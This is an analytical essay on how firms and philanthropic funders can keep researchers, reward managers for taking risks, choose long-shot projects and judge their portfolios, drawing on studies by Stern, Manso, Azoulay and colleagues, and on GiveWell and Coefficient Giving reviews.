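The correlation of 0.69 doesn't show that firms are trying to keep their staff. Research projects often last several years, which would make spending steady even if scientists were easy to replace. Crouzet and Eberly's explanation, that firms invest because research itself resolves uncertainty, doesn't involve staff either. A better test would be whether spending is steadier in firms whose researchers are harder to replace.

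A firm can sometimes reduce its research staff by not replacing people who leave. This avoids the cost of layoffs, but the firm doesn't choose who goes, and the people with the best outside offers may be the ones it most needs.

### Freedom to do science as part of the pay

A firm may be able to keep researchers for less money if it lets them publish or choose their own topics. The best-known evidence is Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), published in a journal in 2004.

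Able scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, so comparing different scientists hides any trade-off between the two. Stern instead compared different job offers to the same person. In 1998 and 1999 he surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent jobs, and used the 66 who had received at least two research offers. They had 166 offers in total, of which 123 had the information needed to compare salaries.

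Across all the offers, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 3% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less. Offers with stronger incentives to publish also paid less. Stern calculated that a science-oriented firm paying its researchers 20% less could employ nearly 15% more of them for the same research budget.

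The 25% figure is fragile. More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so at most about a dozen in the salary comparison did not. When Stern left out academic jobs, the discount was smaller and only marginally significant. People with several offers may also be better scientists than average, with a stronger interest in publishing.

A larger study, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), used data on more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. It found that they varied a great deal in how much they valued being allowed to publish. Some would hardly give up publishing for any salary, but over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who thought themselves very able, or who trained at leading institutions, wanted more pay to give up publishing.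 They also wanted higher salaries than other candidates for jobs that allowed it.

Freedom to publish is therefore most useful for keeping researchers who value it, and a firm should find out who they are before relying on it. The firm may also lose the odd jobs its researchers do. In the first example, the team's salaries are 10 and its odd jobs are worth 2, so its net cost is 8 a year. If the firm lets the researchers spend all their time on their own science, the odd jobs stop. With a 10% discount on salaries, the team would then cost 9 a year, more than before. With Stern's 25% discount, it would cost 7.5, and the firm should keep it even if the option is worth only 7.9.

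These discounts come from people choosing new jobs. An existing team is unlikely to accept a pay cut in return for freedom, though its members may turn down better-paid offers elsewhere. Publishing might also improve the firm's ability to use outside research, but it shows competitors whom to hire.

### Keeping researchers away from rivals

A firm may also pay researchers it doesn't need so that no one else hires them. *Google uses a clever trick to stop execs from leaving* (Snyder, 2015) describes a Business Insider report that Google had an informal "bench" of senior staff and engineers, who could draw a salary for months or even years without an active role. Anonymous sources said one engineer could take up to eight months to decide what to do next.

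An unnamed Google executive said that keeping people between projects kept their knowledge available in case the company needed it, and "helps keep people off the market." The executive also said it cost Google very little compared with letting someone leave and start the next Facebook. These accounts don't show how many people Google kept this way, how often it called them back, or whether any of them would have started a competitor.

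The two motives need separate calculations. Suppose a firm has a business worth 1,000, and a researcher who joined a start-up would raise the chance of losing it by one percentage point. Keeping the researcher is then worth up to 10, even if they do no more useful work for the firm. But if the start-up has a 70% chance of finding someone equally good, keeping the researcher is worth only 3.

The value of this strategy therefore depends on how easily rivals can find other researchers. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) model this relationship in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, where "defensive hiring" means an established firm recruiting researchers to raise the wages that potential competitors must pay.

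In the model, the established firm first sets the wage for researchers in its industry and hires as many as it wants. Start-ups then decide whether to hire from those who remain, at the same wage. Each start-up needs one researcher, and start-ups differ in their chances of producing an invention that would displace the established firm. A higher wage keeps out start-ups with lower chances of success. If displacing the established firm would be worth 100 after the costs of entry, hiring is worthwhile only for start-ups with at least a 10% chance of success when the wage is 10, and at least a 15% chance when the wage is 15.

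The wage that maximises the established firm's profit is

w = M − (n − π × d) / h

- M is the extra profit from one more researcher's work.
- n is the number of researchers the firm employs.
- π is the profit it would lose if a start-up displaced it.
- d is how much a small rise in the wage reduces the chance of that happening, per unit of wage.
- h is how many more researchers the firm must hire to raise the wage by one unit.

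If the firm had no influence on wages, it would pay M. A large employer usually wants to pay less, because it has to pay any higher wage to all n of its researchers. But a higher wage also protects its profit, which is worth π × d. When π × d is larger than n, the firm pays more than M and hires people whose work doesn't cover their salaries. This is most likely at a firm with a lot of profit to protect and relatively few researchers. Both effects are stronger when h is small, which happens when few researchers can move into the field.

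### How scarce researchers are

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured how inventors' work in a field responds to what they could earn there, using US patent applications from 1970 to 2019 that covered more than seven million inventors in 132 fields. They estimated the payoff in each field from the stock market's reaction to new patents, adjusted for the number of inventors and the chance that an application would succeed. When the payoff rose by 1%, the amount of inventors' work in the field rose by only 0.14%. At that rate, doubling the payoff would attract about 10% more work.

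This elasticity fell from 0.17 in 1970–1995 to 0.07 in 1996–2019. One possible reason is that research has become more specialised, so it takes longer to learn a new field. Estimates for individual fields range from close to zero to 2.27 for electronic circuits. A firm whose rivals can easily recruit from neighbouring fields has little reason to hire defensively.

The study then looked for signs that established firms' research kept competitors out. In industries where listed companies spent more on R&D than usual, fewer new firms appeared over the next five years and productivity grew more slowly. Companies that spent more also stayed listed for longer. All three patterns were stronger in industries where the supply of researchers was less elastic.

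The effect on new firms is smaller than the paper suggests. The calculation uses the logarithm of R&D, so the estimate implies that the entry rate drops by about 0.5 percentage points if R&D doubles. The paper instead describes a drop of 0.76 percentage points for every 1% increase in R&D, which would mean that a modest increase could stop new firms from appearing altogether.

None of this shows why the firms hired. A company with a very good research programme might discourage competitors and last longer because its products are better. Patent values are also an imperfect measure of what researchers earn, and many researchers never apply for a patent. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used wages and employment instead, they estimated an elasticity of 2.57 for research occupations, but the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 7. The estimate was still well below the one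 for other occupations, but the figure of 0.14 depends heavily on the method.

The strategy also seems to work only for a while. Researchers respond more to pay over ten years than over one, with ten-year elasticities of 0.12 to 0.3. When the study used these longer-run figures, the link between scarce researchers and the three patterns disappeared.

Finally, the researchers simulated what would happen if the elasticity fell from 0.17 to 0.07.

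| | Elasticity of 0.17 | Elasticity of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms' share of researchers | 48% | 54.8% |
| Researchers' extra pay compared with other workers | 12% | 18.4% |
| Chance that a start-up displaces an established firm | 13% | 12.6% |
| Technological growth | 1.30% | 1.27% |

Established firms employ noticeably more researchers and pay them more, but growth hardly changes, partly because higher pay attracts more people into research. Defensive hiring could still matter a great deal to an individual start-up that can't find the specialist it needs.

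A public or philanthropic funder has no reason to stop researchers from joining other organisations. If a researcher would do more useful work elsewhere, the funder should count that as a reason to let them leave. It can still keep a team for the first motive, such as to respond quickly to an epidemic.

### Google DeepMind's departures

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has reportedly paid people not to join competitors after they resigned. *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* (heise, 2025) relays a Business Insider report in which former employees said that some UK staff had contracts that barred them from joining a rival for a time after leaving, while DeepMind kept paying their salaries. The period was commonly six months and could be a year for senior researchers. Google called the terms standard market practice.

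This arrangement can't give DeepMind an option to use the team later, because the people have already left and it only delays their move. Its purpose could be defensive, but that is an inference. DeepMind may mainly want to protect its secrets, since what a researcher knows about unreleased work becomes less valuable to a rival over a year.

More recent figures suggest that DeepMind has found it harder to keep its researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 people per departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for every one who left by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

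Zeki used public information, so it may have missed some people. The ratio also depends on both hiring and departures. If a laboratory cut its hiring from 120 people a year to 20 while 10 left each year, its ratio would show the same fall even though departures had not risen.

The departure figures don't show why people left. DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing, reportedly delaying some sensitive papers by six months, and Zeki's researchers think this may have made it less attractive to scientists. Stern's results make that plausible. But current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and the chance to own shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

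The same analysis found that 13 of the 29 people listed as authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had left the company. According to the *Financial Times*, DeepMind had also moved most of the original authors to other work in the year before July 2026, including its Gemini models, enzyme design and nuclear fusion. Reassigned researchers do useful work, so reassigning them costs much less than keeping them on a bench. But to restart the original project, DeepMind would have to take people off their new work and replace those who had left.

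## Who decides, and how they are rewarded

A firm may have the money, staff and risk tolerance to fund long shots and still turn most of them down, because the managers who choose its projects each run only a few of them. If a firm has 150 independent projects like B, each with a 5% chance of success, some will almost certainly succeed, but a manager who runs four such projects in a career has an 81% chance of seeing them all fail.

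Suppose a failed project costs the manager responsible for it $50,000 in lost promotions and future pay, while a safe project costs nothing. If the project's chance of success is p, even a risk-neutral manager will choose it only if success brings a bonus of at least

bonus = cost of failure × (1 − p) / p

If a project has a 5% chance of success and the manager faces a $50,000 penalty if it fails, the manager needs a $950,000 bonus if it succeeds to break even on average. A cautious manager would want more. Halving the penalty would reduce the break-even bonus to $475,000. Failure is 19 times as likely as success, so each dollar off the penalty takes $19 off the bonus.

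### Judging gambles one at a time

Managers might be too cautious even if nobody blamed them for failures. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, so they are too cautious because they overlook how risks average out over many choices. Kahneman and Lovallo also argue that decision makers are too optimistic in their forecasts, because they focus on the current plan and neglect how past plans turned out.

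Suppose a manager feels each dollar of loss 2.5 times as strongly as a dollar of gain. Project B either gains the firm 390 or loses it 10, so its value to this manager is

0.05 × 390 − 2.5 × 0.95 × 10 = −4.25

The manager refuses B. But a package of 150 independent copies of B would rarely lose money, and the same manager would value the package at +1,462, close to its expected gain of 1,500. Someone who judges the projects one at a time will refuse all 150. Grouping them helps because the firm can afford each loss and the manager merely dislikes losing. It wouldn't help a firm that couldn't afford the losses.

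Optimism has the opposite effect. This manager would accept B if they overestimated its chance of success and put it above 6%. A firm that trained its managers to forecast accurately, but still had them judge projects one at a time, could therefore reject more good long shots than before.

### An experiment with business students

In *The Risk of Caution*, Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020) tested whether prizes for risk-taking would make people take risks. They analysed the choices of 191 business and finance master's students at the University of California, San Diego, whom they had asked to act as head of a company's research division. Seven reviewers had supposedly scored each project from 1 to 5. The researchers told the students that projects on which reviewers disagreed more would have more variable outcomes, both good and bad.

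Each student took part in three experiments:

- In the first, they ranked four projects at a time, in ten sets, after seeing every reviewer's score and the average.
- In the second, they ranked ten more sets and also saw the variance of each project's scores.
- In the third, they built eight portfolios from projects costing $1 million to $10 million each, with budgets of $12 million to $19 million.

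A computer then drew a result for each choice at random, using the mean and variance of the reviewers' scores, and added up each student's total. The top 10% in each session won $100 and the top 25% won $25. Everyone received $15 for taking part, and students with terrible totals received no less than those with mediocre ones. Choices with higher variance therefore improved most students' chances of a prize.

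Most students avoided high-variance projects. When two options had the same average score, they chose the one with the lower variance 75% of the time. In the first experiment, they chose a typical low-variance project 36% of the time and a high-variance project with the same average 31% of the time. Showing students the variance widened this gap from 5 to 9 percentage points. They then became more likely to choose a project with a middling average and low variance than one with a high average and high variance.

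In the third experiment, students were about twice as reluctant to choose a high-variance portfolio when their budget was small. This may be partly because students with larger budgets ran out of low-variance projects to buy. The quarter of students with the highest-variance portfolios were three times as likely to win a prize as the quarter with the lowest.

Carson and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that, because more variance raised every student's chance of a prize, no degree of risk aversion can explain these choices. A student already on course for a prize would have done better to play safe. Each decision was also one of 28 that fed into the total, so a single cautious choice did little harm to a student's chances.

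The students typically had five years of work experience, and 37% had worked in research and development. Those with research experience were less averse to variance, but they still preferred the safer projects. The experiment lasted about an hour and put nobody's career at risk, so it can't measure how fear of blame affects real managers. But it suggests that some managers would be too cautious even without that fear.

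Reviewers' scores are a poor measure of a long shot's risk. If seven reviewers all agreed that a fusion project had a 2% chance of an enormous payoff, their scores would have no variance, even though the project would be very risky. Disagreement can also mean that one reviewer has noticed a flaw the others missed. Nor can a scale of 1 to 5 show that one project is worth a hundred times as much as another.

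### Pay that encourages exploration

The prizes in this experiment rewarded only the best results, and they weren't enough. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, works out what kind of pay would persuade an employee to try something new. In his model, an employee works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. The firm sees the results but not how the employee works, and it can't pay a negative wage. In each period, the employee can idle, use the conventional method or try a new one. These are the numbers in his main example:

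- Idling succeeds 25% of the time and takes no effort.
- The conventional method succeeds 50% of the time and costs the employee effort worth 1.
- The new method succeeds 30% of the time at first. If it succeeds once, its chance of succeeding again is 70%.

Suppose the new method also takes effort worth 1. An employee who explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it works and returns to the conventional method if it doesn't. On average this produces 0.86 successes over the two periods, compared with 1 from using the conventional method throughout. A firm with these odds should therefore want exploration only if it can use a better method for at least four periods after the trial.

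The usual way to prevent idling is to pay for each success. Working instead of idling raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points and takes effort worth 1, so the payment must be at least 1 / 0.25 = 4. At that rate, the employee earns an average of 4 from the conventional method and 3.44 from exploring. Both take effort worth 2, so the employee sticks to the conventional method.

To encourage exploring, the firm should pay nothing for an early success by itself, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. If the employee fails first and then succeeds, the firm still has to pay 4 for the later success. That leaves two payments to set: f for an early failure and s for two successes in a row. Exploring is at least as attractive as the conventional method if

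0.2 × f + 0.4 ≥ 0.04 × s

and at least as attractive as idling at first and then using the conventional method if

0.085 × s ≥ 1.1 + 0.05 × f

If the firm paid nothing for early failure, the first condition would require s to be at most 10 and the second would require it to be at least 12.9, so no value of s would satisfy both. The cheapest solution is f = 0.67 and s = 13.3.

| First result, then second | Total pay if each success earns 4 | Total pay under the contract for exploring |
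|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 8 | 13.3 |
| Success, failure | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 4 | 4.7 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0.7 |

The firm pays for early failure because it is evidence that the employee tried the new method. Employees who try the new method fail at first 70% of the time, compared with 50% for those who use the conventional one. But those who idle fail even more often, so the firm also needs a large reward for lasting success. If the new method took slightly less effort than the conventional one, the firm wouldn't have to pay for failure, but it would still have to let the employee continue after failing and earn a reward later.

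The firm must also be able to keep its promises about future pay. With these numbers, a firm that set pay one period at a time couldn't persuade anyone to explore, because it would have to reward early success immediately, and the conventional method is the easier way to succeed early. The employee also needs to know promptly when the new method has failed, so that they can switch.

Manso suggests that firms could tolerate executives' early failures and reward their long-term success through severance pay and share options that they can't use for several years. This is harder with ordinary researchers, because a firm may have no reliable measure of their long-term results. It then has to rely on job security and a reputation for tolerating failure. Manso's contract also depends on there being only two possible results, success and failure. If a firm could recognise a major breakthrough in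 the first period, it might do well to reward the researcher immediately.

Some evidence fits the model. Manso cites a study by Josh Lerner and Julie Wulf in which firms that gave their heads of research more long-term incentives had patents that were cited more often, while short-term incentives made no difference. In a laboratory experiment he ran with Florian Ederer, pay schemes that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation.

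### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known test outside the laboratory compares two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit organisation, usually funded scientists for five years at a time and let them change direction. Its first review was lenient, and anyone it dropped received two more years of money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, typically funded a specific project for three to five years and was less forgiving at renewal.

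*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and depended mainly on ordinary grants. The Howard Hughes group had stronger records to begin with, so the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from details such as field, sex, grants and highly cited papers. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees, and left out 49 people who had no close match in the other group. In their preferred analysis, they then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

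| Papers published | Estimated effect of a Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Among the most cited 5% in the life sciences | +55% |
| Among the most cited 1% | +97% |

The appointees' output didn't pull ahead until four or five years after appointment, so a review after three years would have found little difference.

The appointees also had about 35% more flops, defined as papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of greater risk-taking, but the appointees published more papers of every kind. In estimates that use similar weighting, the increase was roughly 25% for all papers and 31–37% for flops, so flops per paper rose only slightly. Changes in the topics of their papers are better evidence that they explored more, since their keywords were newer and overlapped less with those of their earlier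 work.

The main difficulty with the comparison is that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute tried to pick scientists who were about to do outstanding work, and its judges may have noticed promise that wasn't visible in publication records. The two groups' output followed similar paths before the appointments, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The appointees also had generous research budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. The comparison can't separate the effects of money, freedom, expert feedback and tolerance of failure, because the appointees received all four.

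The blog Nintil suggests the effect may be too good to be true and questions whether the approach would work on a larger scale. Azoulay and colleagues share the second doubt, because their results come from elite researchers and the detailed feedback takes up a lot of leading scientists' time. The study supports giving excellent researchers longer and freer funding, but it is weak evidence that the same terms would double the number of breakthroughs among researchers in general.

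### Combining several people's opinions

A firm with good incentives must still decide whose judgement should count. *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (Böttcher and Klingebiel, 2024) simulates a firm that chooses among projects using the opinions of several imperfect judges. In one example, there are three judges and three projects, and the firm can fund one project.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | True value |
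|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 7.1 | −11.7 | 4.4 | −0.07 | 3 |
| Project 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Project 3 | 5.5 | −4.1 | −1.8 | −0.13 | 1 |

If the firm averages the scores, it funds project 2. It does the same if each judge votes for every project with a positive score, since project 2 gets three votes and project 1 gets two. If the judges rank the projects and the firm adds up the rankings, it funds project 1, which is the best project. Two judges rank project 1 first, and the third can only rank it last, however much they dislike it. The firm would also fund project 1 if it backed the project with the most enthusiastic champion.

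In the main simulations, three judges with the same expertise considered 100 projects, of which the firm could fund ten. Ranking included the best project among the ten 63% of the time, compared with 58% for averaging. Voting worked poorly because about 31 projects received all three votes, and the firm had no way to choose among them. With much larger groups of judges, averaging did better than ranking because individual errors cancelled out.

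Böttcher and Klingebiel add that ranking leaves judges little room to manipulate the result. But a judge could still rank a strong rival last to help a favourite. A bigger concern for long shots is that the model spreads project values evenly between −5 and 5, so no project is worth many times more than the next best. A judge who thinks one project is worth a hundred times as much as any other can only rank it first, so the total doesn't reflect the size of its potential payoff.

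### Letting one champion decide

Some venture capital firms let a minority of partners approve an investment, to avoid missing a rare, enormous success. Suppose that one proposal in 20 is good, and that each of three partners independently approves 40% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 proposals.

| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
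|---|---|---|
| One champion is enough | 39 | 257 |
| Majority vote | 18 | 27 |

The champion rule funds more than twice as many good projects as a majority vote, but almost ten times as many bad ones. If each project costs 10 and the bad ones return nothing, the champion rule earns more only if a good project is worth at least 117 on average, or nearly 12 times its cost. It also needs a budget large enough for about 300 projects. A firm that could afford only 44 would do much better with a majority vote, because 40% of the projects a majority approves are good, compared with 13% of those with at least one champion.

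Champions can also exaggerate. *Resource Allocation Decisions under Imperfect Evaluation and Organizational Dynamics* (Schlapp, Oraiopoulos and Mak, 2014) describes how two drug companies handled this problem. GlaxoSmithKline split its early research among six centres and gave staff substantial rewards for advancing their own centre's drugs, which raised concerns about fierce competition between centres. Wyeth instead tied bonuses to the whole organisation's results, but worried that this failed to reward exceptional teams.

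In Schlapp and colleagues' model, two managers each evaluate a project and report to the firm. If tests are precise, the firm should reward managers mostly for their own projects. If the product is novel and the tests are unreliable, it should tie their pay to the firm's overall performance, so they have less reason to hide bad news. A firm that uses champions for long shots should therefore be wary of paying them for getting their own projects approved.

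### Giving one person discretion

Programme managers with discretion, like the directors at ARPA-E, can approve a project without persuading a committee. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulations, a single generalist almost always did worse than three judges together. Sending each project to the judge who knew its field best was the most effective method when the judges' expertise covered a wide enough range. But with a tight budget, this advantage largely disappeared unless the firm sent at least 87% of projects to the right judge. Finding the right judge could be difficult for a project in a new field with no obvious expert.

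Discretion can also rescue a project that every reviewer dislikes, which no way of combining their scores could do. Azoulay and colleagues describe how the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammals, had almost no chance of working. They funded the grant and advised him to drop that project. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it, had strong results within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Scientists who ignored similar advice and failed are less likely to be written about, so this case can't show how often researchers should overrule reviewers.

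### Setting aside a separate budget

A firm can also set aside part of its budget for long shots, so that they compete only with each other. This is useful if managers consistently prefer safer projects, as the students did. It can also protect a division from losing funding after a failed experiment. Manso cites evidence that managers in conglomerates avoid novel projects because they fear headquarters will move resources elsewhere if the projects fail.

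A firm that ring-fences a budget for long shots may fund a poor one while rejecting a better ordinary project. When Böttcher and Klingebiel divided the budget among separate groups of judges, the firm in their study usually chose worse projects, although the quality of its choices fell less with ranking than with other methods. A firm should therefore be willing to leave some of a ring-fenced budget unspent.

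A separate budget may not remove the fear of failure. Manso reports that Bank of America created a central fund for experiments and used 25 branches to test new services. The bank told the team to expect 30% of its experiments to fail, but only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader said they were still trying to win acceptance within the bank and worried that too many failures would prevent it. Executives then considered raising the target failure rate to 40%. Such a target could encourage bolder experiments, but a team could also meet it by running bad ones.

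### Whether tolerance protects poor work

One objection to tolerating failure is that lazy or untalented people will benefit too. Manso's contract limits this problem by rewarding exploration more than idling, but people who idle still earn fairly well. In the example, someone who explores earns 2.67 on average after subtracting the cost of their effort, while someone who idles in both periods earns 2.08.

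A firm can improve on this by looking at the work as well as its results. Manso says a firm with some evidence of what an employee did should base part of their pay on it. A researcher who ran a decisive experiment and reported a clear negative result has done the job, but a firm that tolerates failed projects still has no reason to excuse someone who can't say what they tested or learned. The firm can also end a failed project at its agreed stopping point without punishing the person who ran it.

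Tolerance of failure can also be temporary. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute ended about 15% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. A scientist's output had no clear effect on the first decision but strongly affected the second.

When a project fails, it is hard to tell whether the manager lacked talent or the idea was bad. Thakor (2023), in *Explore or Exploit?*, models a firm that learns about both from the same result. If managers are cheap to replace, the firm fires them after any failure. Motivating managers to work on novel projects is then especially expensive, because a capable manager who works hard can still lose their job if the idea is wrong. Firms in the model therefore choose novel projects only when replacing managers is expensive, and accept that some weak managers will stay.

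Some firms might instead appoint leaders who are naturally bold. Carson and colleagues suggest considering risk preferences when hiring and promoting research managers, because students who liked risk chose more high-variance projects. But only 12% of the students, about 23 people, liked risk. Carson and colleagues also cite research finding that overconfident chief executives invested more in risky projects and produced more innovation in innovative industries.

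Overconfidence can offset excessive caution, but only up to a point. The manager who felt losses 2.5 times as strongly as gains needed to believe that B had at least a 6% chance of success. If that manager doubled every estimate, they would accept projects like B with a true chance as low as 3%, close to the firm's break-even point of 2.5%. If they tripled every estimate, they would accept projects with a 2% chance, which lose money on average. Nobody can set a leader's overconfidence this precisely, and leaders may be most overconfident about their own ideas, so a firm that appoints a bold leader should get its estimates of success from someone else.

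## Judging a portfolio when most projects fail

Suppose a funder pays for twenty independent projects, each with an estimated 10% chance of success, and all of them fail. The funder may have been unlucky, or its estimates may have been far too high. If the estimates were right, all twenty would fail 12% of the time (0.9^20). If the true chance was only 2%, all twenty would fail 67% of the time (0.98^20). The result therefore favours 2% over 10% by about 5.5 to 1.

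### Bad luck or bad judgement

The conclusion depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand as well as on that ratio. An evaluator who thought the two figures equally likely should now think there is an 85% chance that the lower one is right. One who had good reasons to trust the funder, and was 90% sure of its estimates, should still be 62% sure of them.

A success or two would change the result completely.

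| Successes in twenty projects | Probability if the true chance is 10% | Probability if the true chance is 2% | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 67% | 2%, by 5.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | Neither |
| 2 | 29% | 5% | 10%, by 5.4 to 1 |

If a success pays 40 times a project's cost, as it does for project B, then on average a portfolio with a 10% success rate returns four times its cost, and one with a 2% rate loses a fifth of its money. A funder with one success in twenty projects could have either portfolio. The funder would have to see 36 failures in a row for the evidence to favour the 2% rate by 20 to 1.

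The evidence is weaker still if the projects could all fail for the same reason. Suppose all twenty rely on one scientific idea, and each has a 20% chance of success if the idea is right. If the idea has a 50% chance of being right, each project has a 10% chance overall, and all twenty fail 51% of the time. If the idea has only a 10% chance, each project has a 2% chance overall, and all twenty fail 90% of the time. The ratio is now only 1.8 to 1, about the same as seven independent failures would give.

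### What a funder can judge sooner

Early milestones can be better evidence about a portfolio than final failures, which were likely anyway. Suppose a funder gave each of its twenty projects a 50% chance of passing a first test, and only four passed. This result is 41 times as likely if the true chance was 25% as if it was 50%. But the test has to be one that a project must pass to succeed. Hiring staff on time, for example, is weak evidence that a reactor will work.

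An evaluator can also look at how quickly the funder stopped weak projects and how much it spent to identify them. If twenty projects that cost 10 each all fail, a funder that ran every one to the end has spent 200. A funder that stopped 15 of them after tests costing 1 each has spent only 65.

GiveWell checks its past grants in reviews it calls lookbacks. In 2022 it granted about $65 million for dispensers that let households add chlorine to their drinking water. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* describes how a separate study in Kenya found far less chlorine in people's water than the funded charity's own monitoring had indicated. After independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi, GiveWell concluded that about a third as many people were using the dispensers as it had estimated, and it didn't renew the grant. A funder should therefore arrange some measurements that the people it funds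 don't control.

Stopping quickly can also do harm. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* describes a vitamin A programme that left two Nigerian states soon after starting there because new estimates suggested it wasn't cost-effective enough. The quick exit may have strained relations with the state governments, and the lack of a plan for handing over the work may have contributed to a later fall in the number of children receiving vitamin A.

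A funder has learned from a failure if it can name a later decision that the failure changed. GiveWell now estimates that the vitamin A grant will prevent about 450 deaths instead of 2,200, because fewer children lacked the vitamin than GiveWell had assumed and more would have received it without the grant. GiveWell has since started speaking to more local officials before making grants and comparing noisy state-level data with other sources. In the same review, a programme that paid caregivers to have children vaccinated prevented about 7,900 deaths instead of the expected 4,300.

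These two programmes had much better evidence than a typical long shot, yet one forecast was almost five times too high and the other was too low by nearly half. Reviews can also be wrong. Twelve days after publishing these two reviews, GiveWell found a mistake that had led it to underestimate the deaths prevented by the vaccination programme by roughly half.

### Scoring forecasts

A funder that writes its forecasts as probabilities can score them. The most common measure is the Brier score:

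Brier score = the average of (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This example has four invented forecasts for one project.

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team hires a chemist by June | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A prototype works by December | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Another laboratory repeats the result | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
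| A company licenses the technology | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.87, so the score is 0.87 / 4 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 from saying 90%.

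Coefficient Giving has applied this rule to its own grants. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 predictions by its staff, of which they had marked 743 as true or false. The average score was 0.217. Staff were mostly well calibrated: events they gave a 60% chance, for example, happened about 60% of the time. The exception was predictions they were over 90% sure of, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of those.

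Choosing projects well takes more than good calibration. Someone who gave every event a 50% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated here, since about half the events happened, but couldn't have told a promising grant from a poor one. Forecasters also need resolution, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. On a scale where 0 is worst and 0.25 is best, Coefficient Giving's staff scored 0.037. Prieto says a colleague suggested that the low score was because staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes, without gathering much information.

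The scores may also make the staff look more accurate than they were, because they usually judged their own predictions and hadn't yet scored 487 that were overdue. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar check on 198 forecasts. GiveWell's researchers were slightly too pessimistic about unlikely events and slightly too optimistic about likely ones. They also tended to expect work to finish sooner than it did.

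Neither check shows whether these funders can recognise a future breakthrough. About half of Coefficient Giving's predictions were for events within two years, and only 13% were for events four or more years away. Older long-range forecasts are little help, because they were often too vague for anyone to judge their accuracy (Muehlhauser, 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*).

The Brier score is also a poor guide to very small chances. If projects have a true chance of 2%, a funder that says 2% will score 0.020 on average and one that says 10% will score 0.026. Both scores look excellent beside 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, though the second funder has overstated the chance fivefold and may be losing money as a result. A better test is to group all forecasts of about 10% and count how many came true.

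### The argument for hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving has said that it expects many of its grants to fail. In April 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that philanthropy may be a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as its expected value was high enough. For example, he would regard a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as equal to one certain to prevent 500.

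Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect the best grants to be risky. Philanthropists funded early research behind the contraceptive pill and the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries, before either was sure to succeed. They can also wait longer for results than most investors and don't have to justify each decision to voters. Venture capitalists, whose work is similar in some ways, already rely on a few big successes.

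He concluded that a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, since ideas with both have usually attracted money already. It also shouldn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He thought a funder should even be willing to back a project supported by its staff's friends and few others, after disclosing the connection and looking for the best counter-arguments.

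Karnofsky acknowledged that a funder following this advice would often look overconfident and might be. He thought outsiders could still tell the approach from arrogance, because a good funder would admit its doubts, study the case against its ideas and deal honestly with people. These standards are reasonable, but a funder can meet them and still choose bad projects. The approach also sets aside most of the usual evidence in favour of a grant, so the results matter even more.

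### What the funder changed

The revised version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the comparison between the two $1 million grants and still doesn't require consensus, but it drops the line about work that is more than 90% likely to fail. In 2016 Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy would fail. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good.

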